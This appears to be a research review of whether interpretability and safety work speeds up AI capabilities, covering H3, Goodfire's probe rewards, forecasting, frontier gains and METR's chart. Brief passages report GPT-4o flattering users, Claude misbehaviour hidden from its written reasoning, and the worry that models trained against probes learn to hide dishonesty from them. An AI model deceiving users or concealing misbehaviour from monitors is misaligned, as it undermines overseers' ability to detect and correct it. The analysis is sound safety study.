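The case people cite most often began with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic found inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. When a token (a word or part of a word) reappears in a text, an induction head retrieves what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, this helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that such mechanisms account for most of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given.

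Transformers use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so their computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry a summary forward from one token to the next. Their computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length, but in 2022 they were still clearly worse than transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why.

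They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, the model sees a string of symbols, one of which is a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model must repeat the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a letter, and must give the number paired with that letter. The table shows accuracy in percent. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state space models, and H3 is the new design.

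| Model | Induction head | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across a text. They designed H3 to supply both:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

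The layer computes three signals, K, V and Q, from each token. Suppose it has to remember that "a" goes with 2. K is on only when the token is "a", and the short memory delays K by one step, so the delayed signal is on when the 2 arrives. Multiplying the delayed K by V, which carries the token's value, lets the 2 through and blocks the other numbers. The long memory then holds the 2. When "a" appears again, Q turns on, and multiplying Q by the long memory's output gives the answer, 2.

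The design also helped with real text. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. H3 scored 21.0, close to a transformer's 20.6 and well below the older state space models' 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid that kept two attention layers out of twelve scored 19.6, better than the transformer. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 55.5% and 54.6% for two transformers of the same size. Another hybrid, about half that size, generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

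Interpretability deserves only part of the credit. The speed comes from the general properties of state space models, and associative recall came from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, not from the work on induction heads. H3 also contributed less to the hybrid's success than it seems. A hybrid made from Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction head task, reached a perplexity of 19.8, only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid. Without attention layers, the gap was 3 points. It presumably shrinks because the hybrid's two attention layers already supply the missing abilities.

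No developer of a leading model seems to have credited H3, although companies that keep their designs secret would have no reason to. Some members of the H3 team then built a successor called Hyena and thanked interpretability researchers for their inspiration. In 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, and Albert Gu created Mamba, a better-known state space model, and some developers have since released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. The research on induction heads may therefore have had a small influence on commercial products, but Dao and Gu were already trying to make state space models competitive and would probably have continued without it.

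### Why few such gains last

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post about H3 and Hyena, predicted that neither would shorten the time to powerful AI by much. The author still took the risk of capability side effects more seriously afterwards, because it was no longer only theoretical.

In the comments, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan argued that the example should change few minds. Earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, but Chan knew of none whose gains had reached the best models or lasted as models grew. He appealed to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human knowledge. The exceptions mentioned in the discussion were a few components that almost every language model now uses, including attention, better ways of recording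 word order, and shortcuts that carry information past a layer unchanged.

Chan did not find the record reassuring, though. If few capability advances last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could still have a very large effect. Suppose ten papers have credited interpretability and none has led to a lasting gain. Even if 26% of such papers led to lasting gains, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty, so the record doesn't rule out a rate that high. If the true rate is 1% and a lasting gain brings powerful AI forward by a month, the average paper brings it forward by about a third of a day, and nearly all of that effect comes from papers that nobody has written yet.

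### The case that interpretability already works

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, rejects the idea that it hasn't improved models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, listed these examples:

- In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier.
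- Induction heads led to better state space models, including H3.
- Research on cause and effect inside language models improved methods for steering them.
- The discovery of register tokens, extra inputs that carry no picture content, improved image models.
- Studies of how transformers represent word order led to methods that let current models read very long texts.

The 2013 classifier is a fair answer to Hendrycks's challenge, though it was already ten years old when he made it. The work on word order matters most for today's models, but Potts calls it interpretability only "in a broad sense". Convergence Analysis used the term even more broadly by including DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which worked out how much training data a model of a given size should have. That study compared the performance of many models and did not need to look inside them. If interpretability covers any careful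 study of how models behave, it has plainly advanced capabilities, because most progress in machine learning depends on such study. Hendrycks meant something narrower, such as tools that find hidden functions in a model, and there are far fewer examples of that kind of work advancing capabilities.

Potts was less positive about safety, writing that he could not yet point to a success story. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem without examining the model's internal mechanisms. The safety gains from interpretability were also small, so an assessment that counts only its capability gains is incomplete.

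### Goodfire and intentional design

In February 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced a $150 million funding round. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out a programme for using interpretability to shape training.

McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Every example also teaches more than the developer wants. A model trained on correct arithmetic written in pirate slang gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each training update into parts that people can label, then keep the arithmetic and drop the slang. Deleting the "pirate" part fails because the model learns another way to represent the same thing, so Goodfire looks for methods that don't oppose what the model is being trained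 to learn.

One of McGrath's aims is alignment, since an AI system with written principles could watch the training and decide what the model should learn from each example. But McGrath is also trying to produce a large capability gain, and expects models to learn from less data and predicts "a dramatically better return to scale" from the computing that developers use.

Goodfire's first major test, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), dealt with false claims made by the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The team trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether a claim the model had just made was false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more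 frequent.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text, which made the model more careful as it continued. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained model making fewer errors. Using the probes and inserted corrections with the original model reduced false claims by roughly 30% without any new training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final results, so any mistakes it made consistently would not show up.

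The training changed scores on ordinary benchmarks very little. Nine of the ten moved by a point or less, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. By the usual controlled comparison, the training improved safety with almost no capability side effects.

The method itself may have a larger side effect, which the ten benchmark scores don't measure. Goodfire found a cheap way to apply reinforcement learning to a task whose answers a program can't check. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check the claims with web searches. Prasad and colleagues hope to use the method next to reduce flattery, a safety problem, and to shorten code and reasoning without losing performance, which would let a model do the same work with less computing.

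### Criticism and defence

Many people in AI safety call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". Their main worry is that if developers reward a model for looking honest to a probe, it may learn to hide dishonesty from the probe, and interpretability will no longer work as an independent check. McGrath proposes using one set of tools in training and keeping another for testing. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model and found that the probes still worked on the trained model, though they accept that more intense training might change this.

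Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He noted that safety researchers, including himself and participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, had worked on the subject for some time. Some goals are easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda was also not convinced that interpretability was reliable enough to serve as a test. But he worried that developers who keep retraining their probes put more pressure on the model to become unreadable.

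The strongest objection in the comments came from a critic who expected companies to adopt any technique that helped their products unless someone had already proved that it damaged safety tools. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily check for such damage, and that doing so was a high priority.

Nanda also said he would be very surprised if developers used these methods on leading models soon, because their training systems are complex and failures are expensive. A commenter disagreed, estimating that the necessary changes would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that adding a probe's score to reinforcement learning would be only "fairly annoying", and noted that the reward model in RLHF already resembles a probe, since it reads a score from the last layer of a network.

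Another critic could not see how investors would recover their money unless Goodfire helped to train leading models. Nanda doubted that a large developer would pay more than about $25 million for techniques it could rediscover. In November, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least $5 billion. The talks took place while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, so its motive may have been safety. The talks still show that a method's commercial importance is hard to judge in advance, even for an expert who works at one of the few possible customers.

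### Which forecasts held?

Hendrycks's forecast has held up well for the best models' general abilities. Nearly four years later, no one seems to have shown that research on the inner workings of language models made a leading model more capable. That evidence has weakened over time, though, because companies now publish less about how they train their best models. The forecast was too strong as a claim about machine learning as a whole, as the 2013 classifier shows.

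The opposite forecast was right that capabilities researchers would want to use interpretability. They used it to design H3, and Goodfire has raised a large sum partly on the promise of such uses. Interpretability has not yet produced the serious improvement that Soares expected, but he expected it if the field succeeded, which it has only recently begun to do.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards safety work that has an effect now or within 18 months. The team uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which Claude misbehaved, and to catch misbehaviour that the model does not mention in its written reasoning. This is Anthropic's own account, but Potts could not find examples of this kind a year earlier. It also makes Soares's forecast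 look less likely, because safety uses have arrived before any large capability gain.

### Warning signs

Past cases suggest that a paper is more likely to have a capability side effect if developers can add its method to their existing training. RLHF only added a stage to the training of models that companies already had, whereas H3 required a new type of model. Side effects also seem more likely when the idea could serve many other purposes, and when it solves a problem that is holding back products.

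| Work | Fits existing training? | Useful for other purposes? | Solves a product problem? | Capability gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on language models | Yes | Yes | Yes, unhelpful answers | Large |
| Induction heads | No | Yes | Partly, the cost of long texts | Small |
| Goodfire's reward probes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, false claims | Almost none measured |
| Analysis of how a small network does modular arithmetic | No | No | No | None known |

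Goodfire's probes resemble RLHF more than induction heads, so they deserve closer attention than their benchmark scores suggest. But signs that fit past cases are easy to find in hindsight. In 2017, the only sign that would have stood out for RLHF was its wide usefulness, and the many researchers who thought it impractical would have predicted a small side effect.

A commenter on the H3 post suggested also looking at whether the research is exploratory or targeted. Anthropic's early work tried to understand transformers in general, and capabilities researchers found uses for it. Research only on how a model represents values should mostly produce results about values. Chan thought it unfair to judge exploratory research by its immediate uses, and another participant added that targeted work can't reveal problems nobody has thought of. Both points concern the benefits of exploratory research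 and don't refute the prediction about its side effects.

Convergence Analysis ranked topics within interpretability by risk. It considered research on an AI system's values much safer than research on its plans, since developers could use knowledge of the plans to improve the system's planning. Explanations for people are safer than explanations for AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. Very specialised work, such as Nanda's analysis of how a small network does modular arithmetic, is unlikely to help anyone build a better model. The group was unsure about research that links a model's internal symbols to things in the world. One reader thought such research would be good on balance, because the model would be easier to control even if it were more capable.

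This ranking is sensible but based on reasoning alone. It would not have picked out induction heads, which don't involve values or plans and were discovered by people writing for human readers. The distinction between human and AI readers is also harder to apply now. McGrath wants AI systems to read a model's internal activity during training and to do much of the testing afterwards, which puts the most ambitious safety plans in the group's riskier category.

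### How well can anyone forecast research?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people can predict capability side effects, but several teams have tested easier kinds of forecast. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers and language models could tell which of two competing ideas from published papers had performed better. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, and could search older papers, got 64.4% of the same pairs right. It reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, while leading models without this training did no better than chance. The model beat the experts by only seven answers on the 45 pairs, but the result gives no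 reason to trust expert intuition.

Researchers do better at ranking their own papers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used rankings that 1,342 researchers gave their own submissions to ICML 2023, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 22 papers that later received more than 150 citations, their authors had ranked 17 first. An author with two papers would be right half the time by guessing, so the skill is real but moderate. Citations also reflect every kind of influence, including influence on other safety researchers.

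Current AI systems can predict the results of some experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much each of 269 proposed changes would raise or lower a score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of them, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. Every model underestimated the largest changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This need not be a bias, since any careful forecaster with incomplete information will, on average, predict less extreme results than those that occur. But it is still a serious problem for predicting side effects, because the rare, very large ones would do most of the harm, and predictions will tend to understate them.

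*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the skill of choosing experiments as well as predicting their results. An AI model planned experiments on eight research problems, such as selecting training data, while a separate fixed model wrote the code. The researchers compared each model with the best attempt by experienced people under the same conditions. The people's best attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

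They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. Predicting that each score will match the previous one gives an error of 0.61 on their measure, and random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed roughly half of the gap between these two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

TasteVal does not test most of what forecasting side effects requires. It supplies the problems, so models do not have to choose which ones are worth solving. Each experiment ran on a single chip and received a quick, clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half. They also labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none that introduced a genuinely new component. To forecast the side effects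 of induction heads, a model would have had to predict that another team would use them to design a different type of network, and whether that network would still be competitive at a much larger scale.

Even safety researchers often disagree about proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, an unrelated benchmark with a similar name, asked experienced researchers to score proposals for safety experiments. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only confident answers, and to 77% when the team also kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. The best AI model matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. These figures measure agreement, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked.

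Suppose forecasting became fairly good, so that a forecaster could correctly classify 80% of papers with a large side effect and 80% of those without one. If 10 of 1,000 interpretability papers were going to have a large side effect, the forecaster would flag 8 of those dangerous papers, along with 198 of the 990 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged paper would stop about 25 harmless papers for each dangerous one. The forecast would still help decide which papers to examine more closely, because a flagged paper would be about 15 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one.

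## Does it matter whether a paper advances the frontier or helps others catch up?

The size of a side effect depends on what the improved model is compared with. A controlled comparison measures a method's *absolute gain*, which is how much the method improves a model. Judging whether a paper has brought dangerous AI closer requires its *marginal gain*, which is the difference between the world's best models after the paper and the best models that would have existed without it.

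A paper can produce a large absolute gain and no marginal gain. Suppose a university team publishes a training method that uses 30% less compute, but the leading developers have already used it privately for a year. Smaller companies can now train better models, which is a catch-up gain. The most capable existing systems, known as the frontier, don't improve as a result. A frontier-advancing gain makes those systems better than they would otherwise have been.

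A method that gives a small gain in a small training run can also give a much larger one at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university team that could afford only the smaller run would report a modest improvement.

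### Turning efficiency into days

Time is a convenient unit for comparing such gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It estimates how much extra computing improves capability by comparing Llama models of different sizes within three families, each with its own shared training recipe. It attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms. On its central estimate, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

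At that rate, an efficiency gain of a fraction j is worth

365 × ln(1 + j) / ln 6 days

A 1% gain equals about two days of algorithmic progress, and a 10% gain about 19 days.

The effect on the frontier is smaller, because the best models also improve through larger training runs. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and that algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3. On those figures, a 10% efficiency gain brings the frontier forward by about 11 days, and a 1% gain by about one day.

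The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no progress to 50-fold a year, depending mostly on which Llama family they use. Historical rates in other kinds of software are lower, with better algorithms often equivalent to doubling the available computing power every one to two years, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies.

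| Yearly growth in efficiency | Basis | Value of a 1% gain | Value of a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Faster end of the usual range in other software | 5 days | 50 days |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2 days | 19 days |
| 10-fold | Rumours mentioned by Davidson | 1.6 days | 15 days |
| 50-fold | Top of the range in Ho and colleagues | 0.9 days | 9 days |

Newer evidence suggests that the rate has risen. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. If so, the 11-day and 19-day figures should be closer together. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that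 outsiders generally overestimate how much computing is involved. Ho and colleagues depend on public figures for training compute, so if outsiders' overestimates have grown, efficiency has improved faster than sixfold.

The pace is also uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that since early 2026, the error OpenAI's models make in predicting text after pretraining has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. In a forum thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that this mostly reflects two years of research reaching OpenAI's models at once, after a period in which the company had failed to scale up pretraining. If so, the recent rate would be a poor guide to next year's.

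AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If algorithmic efficiency also improved twice as fast, it would grow 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, and a 10% gain would be worth about 10 days instead of 19. The sixfold figure is probably too low for the leading companies now, but after a correction of this size, a 10% gain would still be worth one or two weeks.

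### Would someone else have found it soon?

Some researchers dismiss capability side effects because someone else would soon make the same advance. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* estimates that this would probably happen within six months. The writer had avoided ambitious capabilities projects, partly out of caution, and someone else always carried them out soon afterwards. This is one person's experience, and projects that readily occur to one researcher are likely to occur to others.

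Suppose a paper offers a 10% efficiency gain that rivals would have found in six months. For those six months, the frontier is about 11 days ahead of where it would have been, and then the lead disappears. Someone who expects dangerous AI within four months should therefore count the full 11 days, but someone who expects it in 2030 should count very little.

Some of the lead may remain even after rivals would have found the method themselves. The people who would have rediscovered it can work on something else, although saving one person-year in a field of 5,000 researchers brings progress forward by less than two hours. AI's help with its own development could matter more. Suppose the speed of progress doubles every year, entirely because better models make better research assistants. After six months progress is 1.4 times as fast, so a 10% gain is worth only 8 days instead of 11. The rivals'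 discovery then closes 8 days of the lead and leaves 3.

In reply to the rediscovery argument, Christiano says that nearly all science works by making things happen sooner. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a discovery is worthless if it was coming anyway. But if a safety result is valuable because it arrives early, its capability side effect is also harmful because it arrives early.

For a method that produces both gains together, rediscovery does not affect the verdict. Under the difference rule, a paper that brings the method forward by T months has a value of

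T × S − T × X × C = T × (S − X × C)

where S is the safety gain, C the capability gain and X the exchange rate between them. Whether the result is positive depends only on the part in brackets. A short lead makes the decision less important, but it cannot turn a harmful paper into a good one.

If a paper contains separate safety and capability ideas, whether publishing it does more good than harm can depend on how soon others would have found each one. Many more people work on capabilities than on safety, so they would probably find the capability idea first. Suppose the safety idea does 1 unit of good a month and is published 24 months early, while the capability idea does 2 units of harm a month and is published 6 months early. Publishing both then does 24 units of good and 12 of harm, even though the harm is larger in any month when both apply.

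The rediscovery argument also has a problem when several teams rely on it. If ten teams are close to the same result, each can truthfully say that its own paper makes little difference, but together they bring the result forward by however much longer an eleventh team would have taken.

Six months may also be too short for large advances. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the pseudonymous writer pointed out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models were introduced. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. The writer suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a rich and capable rival took about a year to get the full benefit of a technique that OpenAI had already shown to be valuable.

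### Are catch-up gains harmless?

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the *performance effect* lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money. Costs can fall quickly, as when the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

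Suppose a capability takes 100 units of computing, and three developers have 100, 50 and 10 units. A method that doubles efficiency lowers the requirement to 50, so the second developer gains the capability. The first can now train a model that would previously have taken 200 units, and keeps its lead. If the first developer already had the method, publication helps only the other two. A newly published efficiency method therefore helps others catch up without advancing the frontier only when the leaders already know it.

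Even then, a close rival may overtake the leader. Suppose the leader trains 5% more efficiently than its nearest competitor, and a paper reveals a 10% improvement that the leader already uses. The competitor, which has other advantages that the leader lacks, becomes almost 5% more efficient than the leader, and the frontier moves. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within roughly four months of progress of one another, which is close enough for this to happen.

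Pilz and colleagues also expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the developers that invest the most, and then spread. The delay gives society time to prepare, for instance by using the strongest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In other areas, such as biotechnology, attack may be much easier than defence, and even a superior model may not help defenders enough.

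Catch-up gains shorten this delay. At sixfold growth a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing reaches the leader's present level after about 15 months. If a paper doubles the smaller developer's efficiency at the start, the wait falls to about 11 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are already only months behind the best closed ones. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model if someone misuses it.

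Anthropic's disclosure about its computing makes the delay look harder to protect. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses a proposal under which researchers could safely publish algorithmic advances because authorities would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If under 10²⁶ operations is enough for a frontier model, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be sufficient soon or already. One commenter cautioned that Anthropic was describing most of its 2026 models, not all of them, and that its strongest ones may have used more.

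More competitors can also raise the risk even if the frontier doesn't advance. Habryka worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race, which would speed up progress and make regulation harder. Another participant expected the largest companies to welcome regulation, since they could afford costs that would hold back smaller rivals. That may happen, but a paper that helps those rivals catch up would then counteract the regulation.

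The main safety argument for catch-up gains is that researchers need good models to study. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work from inside Anthropic, says this work depends largely on access to frontier technology. That view suits Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping up, but it also applies to outside researchers. They can examine a model's inner workings only if they have its weights, and they may not find some dangerous behaviour in weaker models.

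Publishing an efficiency method helps outside safety researchers only indirectly. Few of them train large models, so most benefit only when an open-weight developer adopts the method, and everyone else then gets the same model. A leading developer would do more for safety research by giving these researchers supervised access to its own systems, and it could withdraw that access later.

Catch-up gains are fairly harmless as long as only the strongest models are dangerous and the developers who benefit are well behind. They become a serious problem when models a few months behind the frontier can also do great damage.

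### Can outsiders tell where the frontier is?

Whether a paper advances the frontier or helps others catch up depends on what the leading developers already have, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Kaplan published Anthropic's internal record of pretraining loss in reply to a similar release by OpenAI, and said that labs rarely share such data.

An outside team could beat every public model and still be behind a private one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's strongest released model scored 179.4 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, while an unreleased November model scored 186.3. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refers to a trend of about 29 points a year on an earlier graph of that index, so the 6.9-point lead amounts to roughly three months of progress.

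Even Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data, so their loss figures can't be compared directly either. Which model ranks higher also depends on the measure. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. A paper on pretraining could therefore lead to a lower loss than any existing model's without improving the most capable model.

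Scores also don't show which methods a company uses. If gw is right that OpenAI was holding two years of unused research, OpenAI's released models would have shown little sign of it. An academic who published one of those ideas in 2025 might have thought it was new to OpenAI, when OpenAI already had it and was waiting to use it in a large enough training run.

Outside evaluators can see more, but may not be free to report it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, citing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals lack some of what it knows, so a paper disclosing the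 same findings would at least help them catch up.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams' access. They would check safety practices and track measures such as how the company divides its computing power. Comparing academic papers with secret training methods would be a different task, and the evaluators would presumably face similar limits on what they could say.

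An outside team that finds a 10% efficiency gain can therefore give only a range for how far the gain advances the frontier. The frontier does not move if the leading developers already use the method and none of their rivals can overtake them with it. It advances by about 11 days if the method is new to everyone, and could advance by much more if the method works better at a scale the team could not afford to test.

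## Does safety research speed up AI through attention, recruits and investment?

A paper that improves no model can still hasten powerful AI. It may convince investors that AI is about to become very capable, or train someone who later joins a capabilities team. It may also fix a fault that was keeping a product off the market. Benchmarks don't measure these effects, so the evidence is mostly testimony, surveys and documents written for investors.

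### Warnings as advertisements

Warning people that AI could become powerful enough to endanger humanity also tells them that it could become very powerful, which some find attractive. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, had done more than anyone else to speed it up. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Similarly, when Habryka explained why he was closing an office for safety researchers, he wrote that alignment ideas and the communities around them had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably had a large effect on when powerful AI would arrive.

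Altman may have been teasing a fierce critic, and nobody knows when similar companies would have started otherwise. Both men were also describing years of essays, conversations and introductions, which are hard to trace to a single research result.

The best-documented case that involves a research result is a chart from METR, the testing organisation. METR gives models software tasks and records how long people need for each one. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months.

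In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital used this trend in an essay for founders, *2026: This is AGI*, which calls the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". The essay takes its growth rate entirely from an organisation that exists to warn about AI. It starts from agents that work reliably for about 30 minutes. An eight-hour working day is 16 times as long, which is four doublings, or 28 months, and this gives Sequoia's date of 2028 for agents that can do a day's work. At the same rate, Sequoia expects them to do a year's work by 2034 and a century's by 2037, and it tells founders that their ambitious plans have become realistic.

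Like Sequoia, many investors use the chart to argue for betting on AI, according to a summary of Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg podcast episode with two METR staff members. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the measure, notes that the chart was also the main input to the timelines forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that millions of people, including the US Vice President, have read, watched or heard.

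METR tried to correct some of the enthusiasm with a note in which one of the chart's main authors wrote that people overstated the chart's precision, and that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own (METR, 2026). Latent Space contrasts the millions of views that the hype received with 69,000 for METR's corrections. Sequoia was too cautious about the pace of progress, though. According to METR's note, time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months.

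The attention also depended on which result METR put first. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR had also ranked its tasks by how closely they resembled messy, real work. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Transformer argues that a graph of this result could reasonably have been the main one and would have had much less impact.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much money the chart brought in. Habryka put ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion. If the chart had a hundredth of that effect, or $100 million, it would have brought powerful AI forward by about two to three hours using Christiano's conversion from money to time, or by between half a day and a little over a day using Habryka's. Investment has grown since 2023, so the same sum would now have a smaller effect.

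### Is the publicity worth it?

Christiano, whose research organisation set up the team that became METR, argued in 2023 that publishing what AI agents can and cannot do significantly reduces risk, even if it increases investment in AI. His argument covered test results, the tests themselves and small improvements in agent design that researchers could not easily separate from the results.

Soares was less hopeful because he thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared. He would have preferred immediate work on hard limits. If he is right, a measurement that alarms people would provide little protection, but investors could act on it immediately.

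When the funder Open Philanthropy began paying for better measurements of AI agents, its team agreed that speeding up AI was harmful, other things being equal, but expected the benefits to be larger. It asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on existential risk from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, and 25 of them leaned positive. However, the people surveyed were likely to value such research, and about a third of them did not answer.

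The results continue to interest both regulators and investors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for November, adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Regulators have reason to worry about that, but investors may notice only the rapid improvement.

It is less clear that warnings of danger attract investment. If they did, we would expect a company raising money to emphasise them. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its planned public share sale in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The business plan he describes depends on using AI to build better AI. A prospectus is a cautious legal document, so it is weak evidence of what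 founders tell investors in private. But this one suggests that capability attracts investors and that fear of catastrophe is a concern for companies to explain away. METR's chart is consistent with this, since Sequoia used its growth curve without the warning.

### Who moves from safety to capabilities?

Training programmes for safety researchers teach skills that capabilities teams also want. One of the largest is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed participants from its first four programmes, and 72 replied. Of these, 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

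MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because it included people who were outside the survey's scope or had replied late. MATS still described all three people from those programmes who had chosen the capabilities option. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of these also worked on alignment. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety, which few people would call capabilities work.

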